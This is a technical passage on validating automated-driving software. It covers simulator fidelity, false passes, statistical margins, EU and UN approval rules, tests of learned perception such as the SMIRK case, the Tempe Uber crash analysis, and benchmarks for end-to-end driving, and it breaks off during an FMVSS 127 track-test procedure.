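A simulator can correct the images by drawing them from the car's new position, but the other road users may still follow their recorded paths. The car behind then keeps driving at 50 km/h. If the tested car brakes at a steady 3 m/s², the car behind runs into it after about 3.2 seconds, although almost any real driver would have slowed down.

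Replayed traffic can also let a bad manoeuvre pass. If a driver in the recording braked to let the car merge, the replayed driver brakes at the same moment whatever the tested car does, so software that merges without checking for a gap can still merge safely in the test.

Zhong and colleagues excluded simulation based on recorded datasets from their review, noting that it quickly becomes unrealistic once the car leaves its recorded path. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, treats a test against recorded traffic as open-loop. A simulator that redraws the images but replays recorded traffic is therefore closed-loop only for the sensors, and a team buying a "closed-loop" product should ask which parts respond to the car's actions.

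### Scenes that neural networks rebuild or generate

Neural reconstruction lets the tested car leave the recorded path while keeping much of the look of real images. In a common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents the street as many soft-edged blobs. It adjusts their position, shape, colour and transparency until pictures of the blobs match the recorded images, and then draws the scene from a new position. Moving cars need separate models so that a tester can move or remove them. Nvidia sells neural reconstruction tools under the name Omniverse NuRec.

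Simulated views are best close to the path the recording car drove. If the car never passed the far side of a parked van, a simulated lane change may expose surfaces that were not recorded and that the program has to fill in. The recorded colours also include the lighting at the time, so a wet road can keep the reflection of a car that the tester has removed. Participants in a study of testing at several companies, *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that Gaussian splatting still has difficulty with materials, reflections and deformation.

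Generative world models learn from large collections of driving data to produce the next images from the previous ones and the car's movements. They do not need a recording of the street they simulate, and they can add snow to a street where it has never snowed. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates matching video for several cameras, and the Waymo World Model (2026) generates lidar data as well as images.

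A validator needs to know where each pedestrian was, but generated video doesn't record true positions. The team can estimate them with another perception program, but that program may make the same mistakes as the one under test. Some models accept the positions of road users as input, but someone still has to check that the video matches them. Road users may also vanish from the video, for example when a cyclist passes behind a van and never reappears. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their review that sensor data remains synthetic even when a network has learned its appearance from real recordings.

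### Road users that react

Simulated drivers that respond to the tested car avoid hitting it when it slows down. The simplest ones follow a formula, such as keeping a set time gap to the car ahead. Unless the formula includes a reaction time, they drive better than people do.

Suppose the tested car merges 6 metres ahead of a car that is approaching 5 m/s faster. A simulated driver who instantly brakes at 8 m/s² closes 1.6 metres of the gap before matching the tested car's speed, and avoids a collision. A driver who first takes 1.15 seconds to react, like the competent and careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157, closes another 5.8 metres before braking and hits the tested car. A simulated driver who reacts instantly can therefore make a dangerous merge look safe.

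Simulated road users trained on recorded traffic behave more like people, except in the moments before a crash, which recordings rarely contain. They also learn only how people respond to other people. If an automated car waits unusually long at a junction, real drivers behind it may lose patience and overtake, but simulated drivers may never do so. Small errors also add up. A simulated car that drifts left by 2 centimetres a second is 60 centimetres out of place after half a minute, in a position that may never have occurred in the training data. If it then sideswipes the tested car, the collision shows a fault in the traffic model rather than in the software being tested.

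A team can check simulated road users without the tested car by comparing them with recordings not used to train them. The comparison can cover how large a gap drivers accept when they pull out, how soon they brake and how often they nearly collide. The team can also run each scenario with a quick driver and a slow one behind the tested car. If the verdict changes, the scenario needs a closer look before it counts as a pass.

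### False passes and false failures

A simulator can give a false pass, where the car passes in simulation but would fail in reality, or a false failure, where the reverse happens. As an example with invented figures, suppose a team runs the earlier stopping test, in which the car must stop at least 2 metres from an obstacle, eight times on a track and eight times in a simulator under matching conditions.

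| Run | Conditions | Gap in simulation | Gap on the track | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry, sunny | 5.0 m | 4.3 m | Both pass |
| 2 | Dry, cloudy | 4.9 m | 4.5 m | Both pass |
| 3 | Dry, dusk | 4.6 m | 3.7 m | Both pass |
| 4 | Dry, in the shadow of a bridge | 4.4 m | 3.6 m | Both pass |
| 5 | Wet, cloudy | 2.4 m | 1.7 m | False pass |
| 6 | Dry, low sun | 4.8 m | 0.6 m | False pass |
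| 7 | Wet, night | 0.9 m | 0.3 m | Both fail |
| 8 | Dry, night | 1.6 m | 2.5 m | False failure |

The simulator and the track gave the same result in five of eight runs. A program that always answered "pass" would do equally well, because the real car passed five. The agreement rate is therefore a poor summary. It is more informative to report that the simulator missed two of the three real failures, so two of its six passes were false.

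An engineer has to spend time investigating the false failure in run 8, repeating it on the track and perhaps finding that the simulator draws street lamps too dim. Developers may also change good software just to pass the simulated test. But nobody normally investigates a pass, so the weaknesses behind runs 5 and 6 go unnoticed until a customer's car drives on a wet road or into low sun, possibly with a person in front of it.

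To check for false passes, the team can repeat a random sample of the simulated passes on a test track. If 60 sampled scenarios all pass on the track too, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulated passes are false, as long as the scenarios stay similar. Sixty track runs are expensive, but finding the same errors after release costs far more.

### The same tests on a model car

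Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same scenarios in simulation and on a small physical car with a camera and a depth sensor. The car had to drive round an indoor track and avoid two stationary obstacles. They tested two driving systems, a modular one and an end-to-end neural network trained on camera images from real laps in one room.

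The researchers also tried two mixtures of real and simulated parts. In their vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, it received real sensor data to which the simulator had added virtual objects. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and scenario | Real | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
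|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
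| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car 5 of 29. The simulation gave the wrong failure rate in three of the six combinations of system and scenario. In two of those three, only the real car failed, and in the third, only the simulated car did. The repeated runs were not matched one-to-one, so a disagreement rate per run can't be calculated from these numbers.

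To find out why the modular system failed on the bend, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated car did, so the fault lay in perception. With identical throttle commands, the simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns had little more than half the radius. These differences in motion mattered less in this experiment than the errors in the sensor data.

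Mixed reality matched the real failure rate in all six combinations, which is impressive but is based on very few runs. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 16% and 84%. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would occur by chance in about one in 13 such experiments, but a split as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur in only about one in 126. The tests also used a model car among stationary obstacles, so they can't show how well mixed reality would work at motorway speed, where a virtual lorry would need a convincing shadow.

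### The same tests in several simulators

Comparing simulators costs less than building a track and can reveal disagreements that are just as troubling. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) used searches in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to produce 800 dangerous scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system. When the researchers reproduced scenarios in Pro-SiVIC, the safety verdicts frequently differed. Possible causes included how the simulated pedestrian moved and differences between the sensors in the simulators' libraries.

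*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses disagreements between simulators to filter failures. It calls a failure valid if it occurs in all three of the study's simulators, and invalid if it occurs in only some. This saves engineers from investigating many false alarms, but "invalid" is too strong, because a failure that occurs in only one simulator may still be real. For example, if only one of the three models glare, a failure caused by glare will appear only there. The filter also doesn't detect false passes, since all three simulators may lack the same effect.

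Sorokin and colleagues instead predict when a simple and a detailed simulator will disagree. They first run a sample of scenarios in both and note where the pass/fail results match. They then train a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from a scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. During the search, a new scenario runs in the simple simulator if this probability is above a threshold, and otherwise in the detailed one. With a higher threshold, the search takes more computing time but misses fewer failures, and the researchers consider missed failures the more serious error.

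Across two driving systems and three scenarios, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Choosing the simulator at random did not give the same benefit. The count includes only failures that held up in the detailed simulator, and the comparison did not check that simulator against road tests. A team could train a similar classifier to decide which scenarios need track testing, but it would first need many matched track runs.

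### Checking a simulator step by step

Validation starts with stating what the simulator will be used to test, because one that is good enough for one test can be useless for another. A sensible scope might be "braking for pedestrians at up to 50 km/h, by day, on dry or wet asphalt", which would exclude results about snow, however realistic the snow looked. The team should also list what the simulator omits and decide in advance how large a difference from reality it will tolerate.

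In the matched runs, the simulation has to copy what happened on the track, which may differ from the plan. If the dummy pedestrian was supposed to walk at 5 km/h but the track's instruments measured 4.7, the simulated pedestrian should walk at 4.7. The clocks also have to match. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad's participants had trouble with missing sensor data and inconsistent time stamps, and one said the project had too few runs per scenario to draw statistically significant conclusions. Their advice includes rehearsing the whole process, from recording the data to analysing it, and booking spare days on the track.

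The comparison should cover at least three levels:

- **Sensor data:** whether, for example, the simulated lidar returns as many points from a dark coat as the real one does.
- **Perception:** whether the software detects the pedestrian at the same distance, with similar errors in position.
- **Behaviour:** whether the car starts to brake at the same moment and stops in the same place.

Comparing only the simulated and real cars' behaviour can mislead, because errors may cancel out. Suppose the simulated car detects an obstacle 3 metres too late but brakes at 7.4 m/s² instead of the real 6 m/s². From 50 km/h, the stronger braking saves 3 metres, so the car stops in the right place, but at another speed it would not. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 of the 235 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics,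 and safety outcomes. The published evidence for simulators is therefore weaker than the number of studies suggests. Manufacturers do compare their own tools with physical tests. For example, *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the validation of a toolchain that Volvo Cars uses to develop and verify safety requirements.

The last step is to carry the measured difference into the verdict. Suppose that in ten matched runs by day, the simulated car stops on average 0.6 metres further from the obstacle than the real one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If they follow a normal distribution, the simulated gap in a further run will exceed the real one by at most

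0.6 + 1.83 × 0.4 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 1.4 metres

with 95% confidence, where 1.83 comes from Student's t-distribution for ten runs. To show a real gap of 2 metres, the simulated gap must therefore be at least 3.4 metres. With only three matched runs, the factor rises from 1.83 to 2.92 and the required gap to about 3.9 metres, so extra track time buys a less demanding limit in simulation.

In the table of eight runs, a limit of 3.4 metres catches the false pass on the wet road, where the simulated gap was 2.4 metres, but not the one in low sun, where it was 4.8 metres. None of the ten matched runs took place in low sun, and a margin can only cover differences like those the team has measured. The team has to either exclude low sun from the simulator's scope or add glare to the camera model and validate it again.

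A simulator also represents the computer that runs the software. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* reported that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. If the simulator runs the original network, the matched runs should include a comparison with the converted one.

### What the EU and UN rules require

Regulation 2022/1426 sets out the EU's credibility requirements in Part 4 of its Annex III. The manufacturer has to produce a "simulation handbook" that covers:

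- the purpose of the tests, the assumptions and known limitations of the tools, and a justification of the tolerated difference from reality;
- the training and experience of the people who validate the simulator and of those who use it;
- the origin and quality of the data behind the models, and how engineers calibrated them;
- checks for coding and numerical errors, and an analysis of which parameters affect the results most;
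- validation against real-world data, in scenarios that cover as much of the simulator's intended use as possible;
- the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models, and its effect on the results.

The manufacturer must add safety margins depending on that uncertainty. It must store every version of the tools that produced data for certification, and be able to repeat exactly any run that uses random numbers. The regulation also distinguishes uncertainty that a team can only estimate, such as the variation between identical track runs, from uncertainty that it can reduce, such as an unmeasured friction value.

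These requirements set no numerical threshold for how closely a simulation must match reality. The manufacturer proposes one and has to justify it. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests to check the toolchain, but doesn't have to. Elsewhere, the annex forbids approval based on computer simulation alone and requires the authority to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the vehicle's operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking in March and left the credibility part unchanged. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has issued guidance with an appendix on assessing virtual toolchains.

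The UN rules of 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, take a similar approach. The proposal for the global text, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. An amendment proposed on 10 June under the same short title, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), adds a requirement to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. UNECE's accompanying *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes a framework for judging credibility. At a workshop on 15 October, officials and industry began to discuss how to apply the rules in practice, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

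The co-chair of the UN group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. An assessor who wants a firm limit on the simulator's error will therefore usually have to take it from the manufacturer's documents. The date of those documents matters, because a tolerance written down after the matched runs may only describe how much the simulated and physical results differed.

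## Testing learned perception and driving models

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would still be testing software that nobody wrote line by line. For a learned function, engineers choose the structure of a neural network, and a training program adjusts its parameters, often millions of them, until the outputs match a set of labelled examples.

A learned perception function has no complete specification. An engineer can state exactly what a time-to-collision function should return, but not what every pedestrian looks like. Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" doesn't settle how to classify a wheelchair user, a man carrying a mattress or a life-size figure on a poster. In practice the labelled examples serve as the specification, so any case they don't cover is unspecified.

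Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run, is almost useless for testing neural networks. A network does much the same calculations for every image, so processing one photograph of an empty road can run every line. Passing two similar tests also doesn't guarantee that the network will handle a case between them. A network that detects a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 19 may miss them at 19.5, because a small change in the image can push its confidence below the threshold for a detection.

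Retraining a network can introduce new failures even when it reduces the total. When a programmer corrects a rule for roundabouts, the motorway code stays the same, but retraining on roundabout images adjusts parameters that the network uses everywhere. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 80 of the same 10,000. If only 50 of those misses are shared, the new version misses 30 pedestrians that the old one detected.

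### Reviewing the data as a specification

Testers can review the examples as they would written requirements. They start from the operational design domain (ODD), list what varies within it, such as light, weather, distance, clothing and posture, and count the examples of each combination. If the ODD includes rain at night and the test set has only twelve pedestrians in those conditions, a system that detects all twelve could still miss 22% of such pedestrians in use. The team then has to collect more data, narrow the ODD or record the gap.

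Testers also need to check the labels and the separation between training and test data. A car travelling at 50 km/h and recording 30 images a second moves less than half a metre between images. Randomly dividing a video's images between the training and test sets therefore puts near-copies of training images in the test set, which inflates the network's score.

### Averages that hide failures

A network can have a high average detection rate but still miss many people in a particular group. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in wheelchairs. A network that misses 40 wheelchair users and 60 other people detects 99% of all pedestrians but only 60% of wheelchair users. Testers should set a minimum detection rate for each group, for each important condition, and for combinations such as children at dusk.

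An average over images also does not show when the misses occur. Suppose two networks each detect pedestrians in 99% of images, and a car receives ten images in the time it has to react. If the first network's misses are independent, it misses a pedestrian in all ten images with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the second network detects 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every image and the other in none, it fails completely in 10,000 of every million encounters. Testers should therefore count encounters as well as images, and report the longest gap in detection in each encounter.

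### Corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

To test corrupted inputs, engineers take images the network handles well and add increasing amounts of blur, noise, fog or water drops. This is a metamorphic test, which needs no new labels because any pedestrians are still in the same place. Engineers should report the detection distance as well as a score. The car in the earlier stopping test needed to detect an obstacle 33 metres away on a wet road at 50 km/h. If fog reduces the detection distance to 28 metres, the car has to slow to about 45 km/h. Artificial fog can be too easy if it is a uniform grey layer, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Engineers should therefore repeat some tests in real fog.

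Unusual inputs are clean images of rare things, such as a person in a carnival costume. No list of these is complete, so some developers add a guard that detects inputs unlike the training data. Testers have to measure how often the guard accepts unfamiliar inputs and how often it rejects familiar ones. They also have to check what the car does after a rejection, such as whether it slows down for an object it can't identify or ignores it.

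### Errors that matter to the driving

The same perception error can be harmless or fatal. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian 60 metres away in ten consecutive images, a car travelling at 50 km/h still has plenty of room to stop. In the opening example, where the pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead, the same error would delay braking by a third of a second, and the car would hit them at about 27 km/h instead of stopping a metre short.

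Testers can measure how perception errors affect driving by running the decision software twice on the same scene, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the positions from the perception system. An error counts as serious if it changes when the car brakes or where it steers. This method requires decision software that takes a list of objects as input, and poor decision software can hide perception errors by responding badly to both lists.

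### SMIRK, an open safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the requirements, data, tests and safety case for SMIRK, a braking system that uses a learned model to detect pedestrians, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and its detector is now old, but outsiders can inspect the whole argument, which manufacturers rarely allow for their own systems.

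The ODD is deliberately small: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a car at up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. SMIRK works in five steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds.
2. A neural network called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters, searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. A second network, the guard, compresses the part of the image around the pedestrian and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the detection as unlike the training data.
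4. A set of rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection survives all these checks, the car brakes fully.

The team identified two hazards. The system could fail to detect a pedestrian, which could be fatal, though the driver might still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't there, which could be fatal too, and the driver could do almost nothing about it. The guard is meant to prevent this second hazard.

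The data included eight simulated people, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. It also included five geometric shapes that must not trigger braking. The training data contained two men, one woman and a cylinder. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the final verification with a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which appeared in the training data.

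| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The position error was at most 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the software easily processed the required ten images a second.

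Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences, and the complete system meets only the 3% limit used in the published results. The first row is also misleading, because the team divided the detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. For images with a pedestrian, the detection rate was 99.9% without the guard and 98.0% with it.

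Without the guard, the detector missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of images taken within 80 metres, and the misses came in runs. If the misses had been independent, roughly 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The measured rate was about 70 times higher.

The guard added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, where a miss is most dangerous. Misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for the male pedestrian, but only from 74 to 87 for the woman. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker, so the guard probably worked as intended and rejected clothing that the training data lacked. However, SMIRK's ODD includes road workers. SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection can last for the whole encounter.

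The detector also did worse on pedestrians at the edge of the image, finding 84% of them, compared with 99.8% of all pedestrians within 50 metres. They made up only 0.5% of the images, so they barely affected the average, but they matter because someone who steps out close to the car is likely to enter the image at its edge.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, selected from 2,430 combinations by pairwise testing, and 13 scenarios with shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It began to brake in all 25 of the original pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran from 20 metres away towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had hardly slowed when it hit them. Both runs passed because the test required only that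 SMIRK start braking.

Only four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker, for a total of eight runs including repeats. If the guard wrongly rejected him in 4% of encounters, there would still be about a 72% chance that all eight runs would pass.

Borg and colleagues also found that a simulator limits what a network can learn about objects that are not pedestrians, because a simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it. The network could tell people from simple shapes only after the team had added cylinders to the training data. Real roads have dustbins, statues and scarecrows, so passing tests with cubes and pyramids is weak evidence that SMIRK would not brake unnecessarily outside the simulator.

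### What ISO/PAS 8800 has added

When the team built SMIRK, the draft of ISO 21448 called for a safety case but did not specify how to argue one for a learned component. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) now covers this subject for series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, systematic errors or random hardware errors.

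The document describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. A draft from August 2024 has clauses on deriving safety requirements, choosing metrics and thresholds, designing protective measures around the AI component, and managing data. An assessor who applied those topics to SMIRK would have good reason to ask about the 1% and 3% limits. But the document focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the developer must still choose how to test a given network. In February 2026 the document reached ISO's stage for publications due for revision.

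### The Tempe crash

Good detection does not prevent a crash if the rest of the software uses it badly. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 72 km/h when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed those seconds from the car's records.

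| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
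| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. Its designers had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

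The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, without alerting the operator. The company wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms. After that second, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, because the two companies expected the radars to interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for about five seconds while her phone streamed a television show. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

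A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring computing delays, shows that the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on braking. By the time the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h.

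The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the collision. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and operator supervision, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its own emergency braking switched on. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

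The car would have scored well on detection alone, since it tracked the woman until the impact. Uber's fleet had also driven that route about 50,000 times. A simple simulated test could have exposed the fault. In this test, an object crosses the road at walking pace while its classification changes every half second, and the tester checks whether the car stops. The test needs no cameras or lidar, because the tester can write the changing labels directly into the object list.

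Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### When one network does the driving

Investigators could trace the software's errors in the Tempe crash because separate parts of the software had recorded classifications and predicted paths. An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data into a planned path within one network, so testers may have no intermediate results to check. If the car slows near a pedestrian at a crossing, it may be responding to the pedestrian or only to the brake lights of the car ahead. Testers can remove the car ahead in a simulator and see whether the tested car still slows, but they first have to think of the brake lights as a possible cause.

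Some end-to-end models also report objects, which helps with testing if the driving depends on those reports. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, to drive whole routes. It keeps a rule that limits the car's speed according to the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without this rule, the number of simulated scenes ending in an at-fault front collision rose from about 15 to 76 out of 433. Engineers can test the rule by itself, but its input comes from the model, so it offers no protection if the model misses a stationary lorry.

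With fewer intermediate checks, testers must rely more on tests of the whole model. Many researchers use NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. The model is given a moment from a recorded drive and produces a four-second plan, which is scored on collisions, progress and other criteria.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether models with good open-loop scores can also turn at junctions. They collected 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that rebuild real streets from recordings. On NAVSIM, four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. The table shows how the same four performed under a more lenient rule when they had to drive the turns.

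| Driver | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The model with the lowest NAVSIM score, garage, did best in two of the three simulators, although its developers had trained it in AlpaSim. The six released models in the study had an average pass rate of 36%. They failed most often by leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with vehicles.

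The explanation is that the models' own driving takes them into situations where they plan worse. When garage planned from the human driver's positions, its path strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of images inside a junction, compared with 12% when it drove by itself. A small error had put the car at a slightly different angle, where its next plan was worse. Gao and colleagues tested this by turning the car 4 degrees as it entered a junction. Three models then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns that they had previously passed, while moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres made almost no difference. When they instead corrected the heading in each plan, about half of the failed turns succeeded.

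They also attempted a repair by training a model on examples of recovering from such errors. It recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate disturbances, compared with 14 for a control model trained for equally long without the new data, but it didn't pass more turns when it drove normally. A team that tested this software update only on the disturbances would have accepted a repair that didn't improve normal driving.

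WA-JEPA's range from 9% to 68% supports a different objection, that such tests partly measure how well a model suits a particular simulator. The researchers checked for rendering faults and found that they did not explain the failures. Even so, none of these percentages is a failure rate on real roads.

Open-loop scores have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one reverses the other. The older open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the human one. Since a smaller distance is better, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1 with the closed-loop driving score. Across seven models the correlation was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. Earlier work had already given reason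 to doubt this measure, because a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best models on it.

For the NAVSIM score, the correlation was 0.90 across eight models. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training data may also have differed between the benchmarks. Their result therefore suggests good designs tend to do well on both benchmarks, which helps researchers choose a design. But an acceptance test has to judge one particular trained network, as the turning study did.

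The closed-loop score is also an imperfect measure of safety because it penalises slow driving as well as collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight models on NAVSIM but ranked fifth in closed-loop driving, which the researchers attribute to its caution. A safety assessor should ask for collision results separately.

Other recent comparisons also show that open-loop and closed-loop tests can favour different models. In *DriveE2E* (2025), VAD had the smallest open-loop error of five models, but UniAD drove best in closed loop. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model that came much closer to collisions when driving by itself than in its training data. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop measures often penalise safe alternatives to what the human driver did, and recommends combining recorded data with a closed-loop test in which other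 traffic reacts. This combination is a sensible minimum for acceptance, with the open-loop test used mainly to reject bad versions quickly.

### Whether testing is enough

People who favour end-to-end systems can point out that an acceptance test measures behaviour, so testers don't need to know how the software works. Separate modules don't guarantee safety. Anyone on Uber's team could have inspected its car's object list, yet the fatal error arose from how one module used another's results. A single network has no such interface, and a developer with a large fleet can collect far more real situations than any test team could invent.

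*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla runs a new network silently in customers' cars, without letting it control them. More than 200 triggers detect likely errors, and Tesla uses the collected data to retrain the network and extend its tests. But this is open-loop testing, which the turning study suggests misses many failures. Ullrich and colleagues also note that Tesla had not explained the safety argument for then letting the network drive.

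The opposing argument is that a finite number of tests supports a general claim only if the system behaves similarly in similar situations. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found end-to-end models that passed a hard case and failed an easier one, and a 4-degree turn can have the same effect. Statistical testing avoids this assumption but requires a very large amount of testing. In BMW's example, engineers could test for a limit of one failure in two million encounters because they could check three sensor channels separately. With a single network, the developer has to demonstrate the limit for the whole system, and retraining may invalidate the evidence.

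Both arguments have merit, but the second is stronger for rare, severe failures. Closed-loop tests can show that a particular version handles common tasks well within a limited ODD. To support a claim of one failure in millions of encounters, the developer also needs a safeguard that testers can check separately, such as emergency braking with its own sensors and software. If that safeguard catches 99% of the network's failures, the network can fail once in 20,000 encounters and the vehicle will still meet a target of one failure in two million. As with BMW's sensor channels, this benefit disappears if both systems fail for the same reason.

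## Testing driver assistance on a track

Emergency braking is often the last safeguard when a driver or another part of the software has failed to detect a pedestrian. Engineers can test it with real sensors and brakes because a soft dummy stands in for the pedestrian, and the car can hit it without much damage.

The tests that most influence how manufacturers design these systems are those of Euro NCAP and the US federal standard FMVSS 127. Euro NCAP, a European consumer-testing organisation, awards star ratings, but manufacturers can still sell cars that score poorly. Once the FMVSS 127 deadline arrives, new cars will have to meet the standard to be sold in the US.

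### From set-up to result

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a car travelling at 80 km/h will brake for a stationary car. Under FMVSS 127, published as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online US code of regulations, the test runs like this:

1. The crew checks that the track is dry, smooth and nearly level, and that the temperature is between 0 and 40 °C. There must be at least 2,000 lux of daylight and no rain or fog, and the car may not drive towards or away from a low sun.
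2. The crew cleans the sensors, warms the brakes to between 65 and 100 °C, and drives the car for at least a minute so that the system can initialise.
3. A target that resembles a car to cameras and radar stands in the middle of the planned path.
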